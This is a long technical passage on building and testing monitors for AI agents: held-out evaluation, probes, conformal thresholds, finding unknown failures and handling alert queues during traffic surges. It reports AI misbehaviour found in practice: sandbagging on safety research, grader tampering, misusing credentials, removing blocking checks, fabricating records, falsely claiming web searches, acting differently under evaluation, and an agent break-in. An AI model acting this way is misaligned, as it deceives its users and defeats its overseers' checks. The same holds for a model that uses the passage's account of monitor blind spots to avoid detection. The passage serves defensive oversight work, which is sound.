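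Flagging a session when either review finds a problem also adds false alarms. If each review wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless sessions, the two together wrongly flag between 0.5% and 1%, or 500 to 1,000 a day if there are 100,000 harmless sessions. The developer could instead lower the threshold of the action-only review until it added the same number of false alarms, so the second review is worth running only if it catches more problems than that would. It is most likely to do so for problems that leave little trace in the actions. Using a model from another family for the second review may also help.

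Requiring both reviews to agree would reduce false alarms, but by AISI's figures it would miss between 51% and 70% of violations. Agreement between the reviews is more useful for deciding which alerts people should read first.

When only the review limited to actions flags a session, the agent's explanation may have correctly cleared up a misunderstanding, or it may have led the other review to accept a violation. An investigator should not dismiss such a flag based on the agent's reasoning alone. If the agent wrote that a user had approved an action, the investigator should look for the approval in the user's messages or the access records, and keep the flag if it isn't there.

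## Testing the monitor on unfamiliar behaviour, tasks and models

Developers can't test a monitor on misbehaviour, tasks or agent models that don't exist yet, but they can imitate the situation by keeping some known cases out of the monitor's development and testing it on those.

### Three kinds of novelty

A new kind of misbehaviour is one the monitor's examples and instructions don't cover, such as GPT-6 Astra's hidden underperformance on safety research. A new environment is an unfamiliar task or set of tools, such as a spreadsheet program for an agent that had only written code. A new agent model may do familiar work in an unfamiliar way, for example with shorter reasoning or different commands.

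These changes affect the monitor's scores differently. Suppose the scores of harmless sessions and of problem sessions each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. Harmless sessions average 0, problem sessions average 3.86, and the monitor flags every score above 2.58. The two curves overlap, so a few harmless sessions score above the threshold and some problem sessions score below it:

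false-alarm rate = Φ(harmless average − threshold)

detection rate = Φ(problem average − threshold)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. These values give the monitor the error rates of the running example. The table shows what happens when novelty moves the curves and the threshold stays at 2.58.

| Conditions | Harmless average | Problem average | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
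|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0 | 3.86 | 0.5% | 90% |
| New kind of misbehaviour | 0 | 2.58 | 0.5% | 50% |
| New environment | 1.00 | 3.86 | 5.7% | 90% |
| New agent model, harder to judge | 0.50 | 3.36 | 1.9% | 78% |
| New agent model, all scores lower | −0.50 | 3.36 | 0.1% | 78% |

A new kind of misbehaviour doesn't affect harmless sessions, so only misses rise. If all 20 daily problems were of the new kind, the monitor would miss ten a day instead of two, but daily flags would drop only from 518 to 510. A new environment is much easier to notice because legitimate but unusual commands raise the scores of harmless sessions, and false alarms increase more than elevenfold.

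A new agent model can make the monitor both miss more misconduct and flag more harmless sessions if it explains its misconduct less and does its ordinary work in ways that look odd. If it only lowers every monitor score by 0.5, lowering the threshold by 0.5 restores the original error rates. Catching 90% of the new kind of misbehaviour would mean flagging about 10% of harmless sessions.

Real changes don't always fit the table. A new environment can also hide problems, for instance when the transcript omits images the agent works with. Astra was a new agent model that also misbehaved in a new way.

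### Holding out whole groups

Developers commonly split their labelled sessions at random, using 80% to build the monitor and 20% to test it. Each kind of problem then appears in both parts, so the test contains nothing unfamiliar. A held-out test removes whole groups instead:

1. Label each session with its kind of misbehaviour (if any), its environment and its agent model.
2. Remove every session in one group, such as all cases of tampering with a grader. Build the monitor and choose its threshold with the rest.
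3. Run the monitor on the removed sessions at that threshold and record its error rates.
4. Put the group back, remove the next one and repeat.

The threshold has to stay the same because the developer has no examples for choosing a new one when a new kind of problem first appears. Reporting only the AUROC on the held-out group would hide the effect of keeping the threshold fixed. When the new agent model lowers all scores equally, the AUROC doesn't change, but detection falls from 90% to 78%.

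A prompted reviewer has no training examples to remove, so the developer has to remove any description of the held-out kind of behaviour from the instructions, and whoever writes them must not have seen the held-out cases. For agent models, holding out the newest is the most realistic choice, since a monitor always has to deal with models newer than those it was built on. Each held-out environment should include harmless sessions as well as problem sessions, because false alarms are the more likely failure there.

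The results below are invented. The developer held out six kinds of misbehaviour one at a time, with 40 sessions of each.

| Held-out kind | Caught | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with a grader | 40 of 40 | 100% |
| Copying a leaked answer | 39 of 40 | 97.5% |
| Using someone else's credentials | 39 of 40 | 97.5% |
| Deleting data without permission | 39 of 40 | 97.5% |
| Getting around a network restriction | 39 of 40 | 97.5% |
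| Hidden underperformance | 20 of 40 | 50% |
| All six | 216 of 240 | 90% |

The average of 90% is similar to the running example's routine detection rate, but the monitor misses half of the hidden underperformance. The average is also 90% only because the developer collected equal numbers of each kind of problem. If hidden underperformance made up half of all live problems, the monitor would catch only about 74% of them.

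The lowest of several noisy results tends to understate the true rate. If the true rate were 90% for all six kinds, the lowest of the six results would still typically be about 84%. A result of 50% is far below that, though with only 40 sessions the true rate could be anywhere from 34% to 66%. A report should therefore give the average, the worst result and the number of sessions behind each.

Held-out tests also fail if copies of the same case appear in both the training and test sets. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) examined a published dataset for predicting whether a small Llama model will refuse a request, and found that 207 of the 969 requests in the test set also appeared in the training set. If a probe got 98% of the repeated requests right and 70% of the new ones, its overall score would be 76%. Developers can avoid most of this overlap by grouping sessions by their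 original request before splitting them.

### Fine-tuned reviewers on unseen misbehaviour

Yang and colleagues, who built AutoMonitor-Bench, also tested whether training a reviewer on easily collected problems helps it recognise subtler ones. They assembled 153,581 training samples, none of them from the benchmark, and fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to label each as misbehaviour or harmless. They trained some versions on a single kind of problem and one on the full set.

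Training on safety violations in code cut the miss rate for that kind of problem from 59% to zero, with a false-alarm rate of 3%, but the same version missed 86% of specification gaming in code. The version trained on the full set produced fewer false alarms overall and detected more safety violations, yet it missed 70% of unseen specification gaming, compared with 49% before any training. A version trained on sycophancy and bias missed few problems in almost every category, but only because it flagged 64% to 93% of harmless samples.

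The rise from 49% to 70% could be because training made the model worse at recognising specification gaming, or because it made the model less inclined to flag anything, which would fit the drop in false alarms. Yes-or-no labels aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. A developer can get a graded score from the same model by subtracting its internal score for "no" from its score for "yes", as Tillman and Mossing did for their prompted baseline, and then compare the versions at equal false-alarm rates.

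Yang and colleagues saw the same pattern in a model twice the size, but they tried only one method of training. Larger reviewers that work from written instructions might do better on unseen problems. The experiment shows that a reviewer can get a near-perfect result on the kind of problem it was trained on and a worse result on another, so it needs to be tested again on held-out kinds of problem after every retraining.

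### Probes on unfamiliar data

Activation probes can also lose accuracy on data from sources they haven't seen. *Latent Undertow* (2026) trained probes on 28 of 29 datasets, tested them on the remaining one, and repeated this for each dataset. The AUROC was 0.998 on familiar data, while the best type of probe averaged 0.918 on held-out datasets. This means the chance of ranking a random pair of examples, one from each class, in the wrong order rose from 0.2% to 8.2%. The held-out average covers only seven datasets, because calculating an AUROC requires examples of both classes. The paper attributes the decline to the training data, where the intent that the probe should detect is correlated with surface features of each dataset, so the probe learns a mixture of the two.

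*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) found larger drops in five probes that detect high-stakes conversations. Their AUROCs were 0.885 to 0.996 on familiar data, and each fell by between 0.20 and 0.28 on a different set of conversations. A probe that learns which tokens to concentrate on was best on familiar data, but one that averages all tokens was best on the new conversations, at 0.774. The two probes that use only the last token did worst on the new conversations, at about 0.69. In earlier work by McKenzie and colleagues, a probe on a much larger model reached about 0.96 on the same new conversations, so a drop of this size isn't inherent to probes.

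Tillman and Mossing's comparison of probing and prompting included two changes of format. They trained probes on English passages and tested them on other languages, and they tested transfer between single messages and longer conversations. They tested each change on harassment and on violence, making four comparisons. Prompted probes, which read the activations after the model has been asked about the problem, matched or beat ordinary probes in all four. Probes built on a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activations as a large set of simpler features, did worse than ordinary ones in two of the four. The probes were trained and tested on the same kinds of problem, so these results concern unfamiliar formats and provide little evidence about unfamiliar misbehaviour.

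Some of their probes even scored higher on the unfamiliar passages than on familiar ones, probably because the unfamiliar passages were easier to classify. A held-out score is therefore hard to interpret by itself. It is fairer to compare the monitor with a second one that had examples of the held-out group, and to test both on the same sessions.

Goodfire made a more ambitious attempt at transfer with its reward-hacking probes. Its researchers took simple synthetic code examples and computed a direction in the model's activations:

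direction = average activation when cheating − average activation when honest

A session gets a high score if its activations point strongly along this direction. To find out what the direction represented, the researchers looked for the internet text that activated it most. They found a passage about computer makers designing processors to do well on speed tests, and another about an image-translation program that secretly stored information it would need later. Neither resembles a short piece of code, which suggests the direction represents a fairly general idea of gaming a measure.

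Goodfire reports that the probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch reward hacking that chain-of-thought monitors miss. This is encouraging for new tasks, but it covers only one kind of misbehaviour. False alarms are also hard to measure when honest sessions are rare. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of sessions with three open models on three benchmarks. At 96%, 1,000 sessions include only 40 honest ones, and a probe that flagged none of those 40 could still flag 7% of honest sessions in a larger sample.

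More varied training data seems to help probes work in unfamiliar settings. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) trained probes to detect when an agent has read instructions that an outsider planted in a tool's output, and tested them on whole settings left out of training. With few training examples, the probe's score rose quickly on the training data but lagged on the held-out settings. The gap narrowed as the training set grew. A developer can use this gap to decide whether to collect more examples, since a wide gap suggests that the probe relies on shortcuts specific to its training data.

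### Probes on new agent models

A new agent model is a particular problem for probes, because each model has its own activations. The difficulty depends on how closely the models are related. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) trained probes on one fine-tuned model and tested them on another, closely related one, in 30 pairings. Probes for harmful behaviour and probes for how a model assesses itself both worked well across models. But neither kind of probe reliably detected the other's signal, even within one model.

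A successor with a different architecture is a bigger change, and the old probe may not even fit its activations. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes probes that avoid this problem by using an activation's similarity to a fixed set of anchor examples, which any model can process, instead of the raw activation. The tests change the dataset alone and then the dataset and model together. A developer who replaces an agent and gives the new one different work needs the second test, because a monitor may work after either change alone but fail after both.

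A developer can also run every agent's transcript through one small model and probe that model's activations. The prompt-injection study tested this by using Qwen3-8B to read transcripts from other models. The developer can then keep the same probe when the agent changes, and can monitor agents whose activations it cannot access. However, the small model has to process the text again, and the probe misses anything that appears only in the agent's own activations.

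### When test sessions differ from live ones

Held-out sessions often come from staged tests, and agents can behave differently in tests than in live use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from live use. All six did worse in the tests. This was unexpected, because people usually worry that models will behave better when they detect a test.

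Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), a news report in Spanish, gives results from a test of whether agents respect warnings and from live cases in anonymised Codex logs. Success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the test than in the live cases. Depending on the model, the agent's reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of live ones.

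The agents' success seems to have depended more on what they thought the test was for than on whether they recognised it as a test. Infobae reports that agents which correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they treated the warning as a trick. In an experiment by Hsu and Arnesen to check this, telling agents only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, while telling them the right or the wrong purpose shifted their success rates substantially in opposite directions.

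The study covers six models, and its test cases match live cases only approximately. OpenAI adds that models that did better in the test also tended to do better in live use, so the test was still useful for ranking models even though its absolute rates were wrong.

Hsu and Arnesen's results for agents also matter for monitors. A developer who used such a test to estimate how often agents ignore warnings in live use would get too high a figure. Test transcripts also contain remarks about being tested that live transcripts mostly lack. If a developer's problem sessions are mainly staged and its harmless sessions mainly live, the monitor can score well by recognising staged sessions, and it will then do badly on real problems.

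To check whether a monitor is recognising staged sessions rather than problem behaviour, the developer can train a simple classifier to tell staged harmless sessions from live harmless ones. If the classifier does this easily, the monitor may be using the same clues. Including both problem and harmless staged sessions in the test set makes those clues useless for telling the two apart.

Replaying real conversations produces more realistic tests than writing them from scratch. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, models judged replayed conversations to be tests about as rarely as they did live ones. Infobae notes OpenAI's warning that inconsistent simulated tool outputs can still reveal to a model that a conversation is a replay, which is a greater risk for agents than for chatbots.

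Even realistic tests are subject to selection bias. OpenAI notes in its account of the replay method that developers usually design tests for a specific behaviour and favour contexts where it has occurred before. Held-out groups share this bias because they can only contain kinds of misbehaviour that someone has already discovered.

### Recognising unfamiliar input

Software can check whether a session resembles the known ones and send it for closer review if it does not. The most direct method is to describe each session with a list of numbers, such as its length and the number of commands, or an embedding (a list that a language model computes to represent a text), and measure its distance from known sessions. The distance should take account of how the numbers normally vary together. For two features x and y, each measured in standard deviations from its average and with correlation r,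 the Mahalanobis distance does this:

D = √((x² − 2rxy + y²) / (1 − r²))

Suppose the number of commands and the amount of tool output usually rise together, with a correlation of 0.9. A session two standard deviations above average on both has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1 from the average and is just long. A session two standard deviations above average on commands and two below on output has a distance of 8.9, although neither number is remarkable by itself. When known traffic falls into separate clusters, such as coding and market research, the distance to the nearest known sessions works better, because a session halfway between the clusters can be close to the overall average but unlike any known session.

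Disagreement among monitors is another sign that a session is unfamiliar. Probes trained on different samples, or reviewers from different model families, will mostly agree on familiar sessions, where the training data constrains their verdicts, but are more likely to disagree on unfamiliar ones. Agreement is weaker evidence that a session is familiar, since monitors with similar training can make the same mistake.

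A monitor's own confidence can help too. A score close to the threshold indicates doubt, as does a split result, such as a reviewer flagging a session in three of five readings. But monitors are often confident about input they have no basis for judging. A logistic-regression probe computes its probability from a weighted sum of activations, so an unusually large activation can push the probability close to 0 or 1 even if nothing like it appeared in training. Offering a reviewer an "unsure" option doesn't reliably help either, as Xu's data-leak tests of language models showed.

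In the running example, sending the most unfamiliar 1% of sessions for closer review would mean reviewing 1,000 sessions a day. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what share of the problems missed by the monitor are in those sessions. If half are, the review covers about one missed problem a day, while a random audit of the same size covers one every 50 days. If only 1% are, the review is no better than the random audit.

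Developers can use held-out tests to estimate the combined detection rate. In the invented results above, the monitor missed 20 cases of hidden underperformance. If the unfamiliarity check flags 12 of those and the closer review recognises them all, the combined detection rate for that kind is 80%. The estimate will be too high unless the developer also excludes the held-out kind from the known sessions used to measure distance.

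Unfamiliarity measures how rare a session is, not whether the agent did something harmful. Most unfamiliar sessions are harmless, particularly after a new tool arrives and thousands of people try it. Reviewers can then save a lot of work by grouping similar sessions and reading a few from each group. They can add the harmless groups to the known sessions, but adding unfamiliar sessions automatically would make a repeated problem look normal.

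Harmful sessions can also look familiar. In one low-severity case that OpenAI's new session monitor missed, the long-running model found that a resource had disappeared and began logging into other machines on the company's network. It also tried and failed to log into some that belonged to other employees. Coding agents routinely log into machines, and this was wrong only because the model had no good reason to do it. A check for unfamiliar input can therefore raise a monitor's detection rate but can't replace the monitor.

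### Conformal guarantees and their limit

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a set of known cases into a guaranteed error rate, whatever the shape of the score distributions. To limit misses, the developer scores n known problem sessions that played no part in building the monitor, and uses the k-th lowest score as the threshold. Flagging every session that scores at or above it gives:

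chance of missing a new problem session ≤ k / (n + 1)

If the threshold is the tenth-lowest score among 99 known problem sessions, the monitor misses a new problem session only when its score is among the ten lowest of all 100. If nothing distinguishes the new session from the old ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank, so the chance of a miss is at most 10%. The same calculation with harmless sessions limits false alarms.

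The argument assumes that the sessions are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Novelty breaks this assumption. In the earlier example, a threshold of 2.58 misses 10% of familiar problem sessions and 50% of the new kind, which tends to score lower. The guarantee doesn't limit the miss rate for the new kind, so it could reach 100%. A new environment can invalidate a guarantee about false alarms in the same way.

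Even without novelty, the guarantee holds only on average. The average is over the different sets of 99 sessions that the developer might have collected, and for any one set the true miss rate could easily be anywhere from 5% to 17%. The average is also over kinds of problem, so the monitor could miss every session of a kind that makes up a tenth of all problem sessions and still meet a 10% limit. The developer can calculate a separate threshold for each kind, which for a 10% limit requires at least nine examples of that kind.

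If the mix of known kinds changes, the developer can restore the guarantee by giving more weight to sessions of the kinds that have become more common. The developer must know how the mix has changed, and the method doesn't work for a kind with no known sessions.

By the same reasoning, the worst held-out result is only a weak guarantee of how the monitor will perform on new kinds of misbehaviour. If the next kind were exchangeable with the six in the table, it would have a one in seven chance of being harder to detect than any of them. The real chance is probably higher, because developers find the conspicuous kinds first.

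### Finding problems nobody has defined

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses people's reactions to ChatGPT to look for new kinds of misbehaviour by the model. Where users' settings permit, reasoning models search past conversations for signs that a user's mood worsened. They then check whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change, quote the evidence, and group similar cases to reveal patterns.

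In one conversation, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data without making clear how much to delete. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, without checking what the user meant or suggesting a backup. The mistake was hard to see until the user ran the code and complained. In another conversation, ChatGPT ended almost every message with the same offer to continue, eight times in a row. Each message was acceptable on its own, but the repetition annoyed the user.

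Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. Checking only those conversations makes the search more efficient but misses most violations. If the mood worsens in 10% of conversations, they contain only about 18% of the violations. The search also misses wrong answers that satisfy the user, because the mood does not worsen.

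Sheahan checked the patterns against what was already known about three models. Without instructions on what to look for, the method detected that GPT-5 sounded less warm than GPT-4o and made fewer untrue statements, which matched public reactions. More capable reviewing models also gave severity ratings closer to those of human experts, and o1, released about a year earlier, seemed too weak for the task. These checks are evidence that the method detects known differences, but they can't measure how many unknown problems it misses.

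For agents that work alone for hours, developers would need other signs of dissatisfaction, such as a user undoing the agent's changes or starting the task again. Replaying conversations can also help. The Decoder reports that OpenAI used this method to discover that GPT-5.1 was using its browser tool as a calculator and telling users it had searched the web, a habit researchers named "Calculator Hacking". OpenAI also gives auditing agents large amounts of computing power to search for failures. According to Infobae, these agents found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that blocked their progress and fabricated records.

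Each newly discovered problem gives the developer one chance to test the monitor on unfamiliar cases. The developer should run the existing monitor on these cases, at its existing threshold, before adding them to its instructions or training data. Over several years, these first results would form a better record of performance on unfamiliar problems than held-out groups would, because nobody knew about the problems when the monitor was built.

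## Planning for a surge in traffic

New agent models and tasks tend to bring more traffic as well as unfamiliar behaviour. To plan for the extra traffic, a developer needs to know how much work the monitor, the investigator and the people who read alerts can each handle. Whichever of these has the least capacity relative to its load causes most of the delay, and adding capacity to the others does little to shorten it.

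### Why delay grows sharply near full capacity

The simplest model of a queue has one reviewer, who handles cases in order. Cases arrive at random, and the time each review takes also varies at random, with many short reviews and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). If the reviewer can complete μ cases an hour and λ cases an hour arrive, then:

mean time in system = 1 / (μ − λ)

Time in system is waiting time plus review time. W is the mean time in system, and L is the average number of cases in the system. On average, L cases are ahead of a new case, and each of them, like the new case itself, takes 1/μ hours to review, so W = (L + 1) / μ. By Little's law, which applies to any stable queue, L = λW. Substituting this for L and solving for W gives W = 1 / (μ − λ).

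For a reviewer who can complete 50 cases an hour:

| Arrivals per hour | Capacity used | Mean time in system | Average cases in system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50% | 2.4 minutes | 1 |
| 40 | 80% | 6 minutes | 4 |
| 45 | 90% | 12 minutes | 9 |
| 49 | 98% | 1 hour | 49 |
| More than 50 | Over 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

Going from 40 to 49 arrivals an hour adds less than a quarter to the traffic but makes the mean delay ten times as long. A reviewer can't carry idle minutes over from a quiet spell to a busy one, and near full capacity there are few idle minutes in which to catch up. One case in 20 takes more than three times the mean, which is over 18 minutes at 40 arrivals an hour and over three hours at 49.

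The formula assumes that cases arrive independently, but one faulty task or new tool can set off dozens of flags at once. If the same 40 cases an hour came in batches of ten, the mean time would be 33 minutes instead of 6. Batches of k cases multiply the mean by (k + 1) / 2. Agents often start in batches too. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) mentions a set of cybersecurity experiments for which OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents.

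The formula also assumes a constant arrival rate. If 80 cases an hour arrive for two hours, the reviewer falls 60 cases behind. Once arrivals return to 40 an hour, the reviewer can clear ten extra cases an hour, so the backlog takes another six hours to clear. A short period with arrivals just below capacity does less harm than the table suggests, because at 49 arrivals an hour the queue takes more than a week to reach its average length.

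### Five busy days in the running example

In routine conditions, the running example sends about 37 cases a day to people. Suppose these people can handle 60 a day, which is 20 hours of work at 20 minutes per case. Suppose also that a new agent model triples the traffic, and that its work is unfamiliar to the monitor, which doubles the false-alarm rate to 1%. The monitor's detection rate stays at 90%, and the investigator still passes on 95% of true flags and 4% of false ones.

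| Per day | Routine | Surge | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 100,000 | 300,000 | 3 times |
| Problem sessions | 20 | 60 | 3 times |
| Flags for the investigator | 518 | 3,053 | 5.9 times |
| Cases for people | 37 | 171 | 4.6 times |

Staff fall 111 cases further behind each day. After five days, about 556 cases are waiting, about 167 of them real problems. If staff read cases in order of arrival, one that arrives at the end of the fifth day waits more than nine days. When conditions return to normal, staff can clear only about 23 old cases a day on top of the new ones, so the backlog takes about 24 days to disappear.

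A little more staff time shortens the recovery considerably. With capacity for 75 cases a day instead of 60, the backlog would reach about 480 and clear in 13 days.

Staff capacity is the bottleneck, so more computing power would not solve this problem. An investigator that dismissed every false alarm would still pass on 51 real cases a day, which is just within the staff's capacity, but no investigator is that accurate.

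### The hidden cost of raising the threshold

An obvious way to relieve staff is to raise the monitor's threshold until only 60 cases a day reach them. The two bell curves used earlier to illustrate novelty give an estimate of the cost. The unfamiliar work raises the average score of harmless sessions from 0 to 0.25, and problem sessions still average 3.86. The new threshold has to satisfy:

0.95 × 60 × detection rate + 0.04 × 299,940 × false-alarm rate = 60

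Raising the alert threshold from 2.58 to 3.22 reduces the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.15%, but it also reduces detection from 90% to about 74%. The monitor then misses about 16 of the 60 daily problems instead of 6.

The usual statistics would not show these extra misses. The queue stays short, and the share of cases that turn out to be real rises from 30% to 70%, so the system appears to have improved. The number of extra misses is probably higher than estimated, because the remaining false alarms are the harmless sessions that look most like problems. The investigator would forward more than 4% of those, so the developer would have to raise the threshold further.

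Staff could instead leave the threshold alone and read the highest-scoring cases first. The developer could also limit traffic to about 105,000 sessions a day, which at the higher false-alarm rate is all that staff can handle. The table compares what happens to each day's problem sessions:

| Choice | Problem sessions | Read by people | Left in the queue | Missed or dismissed earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
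| Read in order of arrival | 60 | 18 | 33 | 9 |
| Raise the threshold | 60 | 42 | 0 | 18 |
| Read highest scores first | 60 | 42 | 9 | 9 |
| Limit traffic | 21 | 18 | 0 | 3 |

Reading the highest scores first catches as many problems each day as raising the threshold, and keeps the other nine problems in the queue for review after the surge. But the investigator still has to process 3,053 flags a day, compared with 493 at the higher threshold. If the investigator doesn't have enough computing power for this, the developer may have to raise the threshold, and should then keep a list of the sessions that scored between the old and new thresholds and review them afterwards.

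### METR's review of the Hugging Face logs

METR's investigation of the July break-in is a rare measured example of a sudden overload. It took place after the event, so nobody was waiting for an alert, but a small team had far more material than it could read. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and ended up with about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used.

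The team first had to wait for data, since the complete message board arrived late on the last day of the first visit. The processing limit then slowed the work, and OpenAI eventually raised it tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute. If the transcripts averaged 5 million tokens, reading all of them once would take 2.7 hours at the first limit and 16 minutes at the last. The safety filters on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did most of the analysis, had also interfered until OpenAI supplied a version without them. A developer can arrange higher processing limits and filter exemptions before an emergency.

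By the third visit, the team was limited mainly by how much it could read. Its AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The team made 12 sweeps of the transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, but had no time to read much of the analysis from three of them. In each sweep, Sol went through every context window, listed the most relevant entries and rated them from 1 to 5. Other AI agents then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, and wrote up their findings. Choosing what to read in this way would also suit a live queue.

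The AI analysts were often unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. Sol was also one of the models involved in the incident, and the team could not rule out that it had misled them. They believed that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but people could not have done the work in the time available.

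The investigation also shows how a quick filter can miss most of the relevant material. For the first two visits, OpenAI had selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion. METR and OpenAI then traced randomly chosen messages back to the agents that wrote them, and estimated that the selection covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. A simpler search for the message board's location found nearly all the rest. When the team traced 100 random messages using the larger set, it found the likely author of 99. A developer who filters what gets monitored during a surge can use a small random sample in the same way to check how much the filter misses.

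OpenAI, the company under investigation, donated the roughly $400,000 in API credits and granted the unusual processing limits. Another outside team might face the same volume with much less capacity.

### What monitoring costs

In August 2026, OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new multistage monitoring system used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The percentage varied widely between training and evaluation workloads. OpenAI described the system in more detail in October.

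A much lower figure comes from Anthropic. In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report that the company cut the extra computing for its constitutional classifiers, which check a model's output for policy violations, from 23% to about 1%. It did so by running a light check on all traffic and a full analysis only on the small share that looked risky. This is also a developer's own claim, and judging an output takes much less work than investigating an agent's session, so the 1% figure isn't a sound basis for budgeting agent monitoring.

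The cost of such a two-stage system is:

overhead = cost of light check + share escalated × cost of full analysis

Suppose the light check adds 0.5% to the cost of running the model, and 2% of traffic is escalated to the full analysis, which adds 23% to the cost of that traffic. Monitoring then adds 0.96% overall. If unfamiliar work doubles the escalated share to 4%, the overhead rises to 1.42%. If traffic also triples, the total monitoring cost is about 4.4 times the routine one, so a developer who budgets for three times the usual cost would run short.

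Srikumar and Nguyen warn that a business that logs every model call, reasoning step and tool call may find the cost of storing and processing the logs impractical. They recommend logging in less detail where the risk is low. But some details are easy to record, and leaving them out causes problems later. The transcripts METR received had no times for individual actions, so the team had to reconstruct them from clues such as clock readings in the tools' output. Most of the reconstructed times were accurate to within a minute, but in a test against known times the worst was about nine hours off.

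### Ways to shed load

Engineers call it load shedding when an overloaded system drops, postpones or simplifies some work so that it can do the rest on time. Monitoring offers several ways to do this, along with ways to add capacity or reduce the traffic:

| Measure | What it relieves | Main disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved computing capacity | Monitor and investigator | Costs money when idle; doesn't help people read faster |
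| Cheap first layer | Reviewer and investigator | Later layers can't recover what it misses |
| Priority by possible harm | Delay for the most serious cases | Low-ranked cases may wait until the surge ends |
| Grouping of duplicate flags | Investigator and people | A real problem can be hidden in a harmless group |
| Sampling | Any stage | Single serious incidents may go unread |
| Slowing the agents | Every stage | Delays useful work |
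| Failing open | The agents' users | Coverage falls |
| Failing closed | Nobody, but it protects coverage | Stops useful work |

In quiet periods, the developer can use reserved capacity to run random audits and test new versions of the monitor, as long as this work can stop at once. The developer should keep a few audits going during the surge, because the monitor is most likely to miss something in unfamiliar work.

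A low-compute first layer can be switched on only when needed. If probes don't normally screen all traffic, putting them in front of the reviewer for a few days saves computing power. In the earlier example, adding a probe before the reviewer lowered detection from 90% to about 86%. But the surge may consist largely of unfamiliar problems, on which probes can do much worse.

#### Priority by possible harm

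A monitor's score indicates how likely a problem is but says little about how serious it would be. A better order takes account of both, and of how long the review would take:

priority = probability of a real problem × harm from each hour's delay / review time

Suppose case A has a 60% chance of being real, each hour's delay would do one unit of harm, and the review takes 10 minutes. Case B has only a 10% chance of being real, but each hour's delay would do 20 units of harm, and the review takes 30 minutes. Multiplying the chance by the hourly harm and dividing by the review time in minutes gives A a priority of 0.060 and B a priority of 0.067, so B goes first even though it is less likely to be real.

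Giving urgent cases priority protects them even when the queue as a whole is overloaded. If a reviewer who can complete 50 cases an hour always handles urgent ones first, interrupting other reviews when necessary, urgent cases wait only for each other. If ten urgent cases arrive an hour, they take an average of 1 / (50 − 10) hours, or 1.5 minutes, from arrival to completion.

The ranking may be wrong. Before July 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on frontier training runs and internal deployments because it considered those the riskiest. The break-in began in evaluations, which the monitoring did not cover. Staff should therefore spend some of their time on randomly chosen low-ranked cases. In the running example, about 8% of the cases left in the queue are real, so reading five of them a day would turn up a real problem every two or three days on average.

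#### Grouping and sampling

A single cause can produce many flags. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, so a monitor that flagged each of them would have produced hundreds of cases about one incident. Software can group flags that share a task, tool, network address or stated reason, and people can then investigate each group.

METR's team reduced the message board in a similar way. About 87% of its 1.2 million entries were pieces of files that agents had split up to post. The team's software searched the text for patterns and assembled 1,048,169 entries into 5,855 files, without a model having to read each entry.

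Three harmless flags are weak evidence that the rest of a large group is harmless. Staff should read about 30, chosen at random, because the first few to arrive may all come from the same user. If they silence the group, the silencing should expire after a few days in case a real problem starts to produce similar flags.

Sampling is useful when even the first review cannot keep up. Srikumar and Nguyen point to computer networks, where engineers handled growing traffic by logging only a fraction of it, such as one data packet in 1,000. Agents' actions are harder to sample this way because a problem may depend on a sequence of steps. Developers should therefore sample whole sessions and review each one in full.

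Sampling rates should be higher for traffic that is more likely to contain problems. Suppose the monitor can read 100,000 of 300,000 sessions, and 30% of the traffic contains 70% of the problems. A uniform sample would include a third of the problem sessions. If the monitor read all 90,000 high-risk sessions and a random 10,000 of the rest, it would read 71% of the problem sessions. The random sample also gives some warning if the developer was wrong about which traffic is risky.

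### Slowing the agents

Slowing the agents is the only measure that reduces both the number of problems and the work of finding them. A developer can limit how many sessions start each hour, lengthen the pause between actions or release a new model to a small group first. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it goes to outside customers. These reviews also spread out the arrival of unfamiliar traffic.

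The right limit depends on how accurate the monitor is. The staff in the running example can handle about 105,000 sessions a day at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If the developer teaches the monitor to recognise the new but harmless work and the rate returns to 0.5%, the same staff can handle about 162,000, so the limit can rise.

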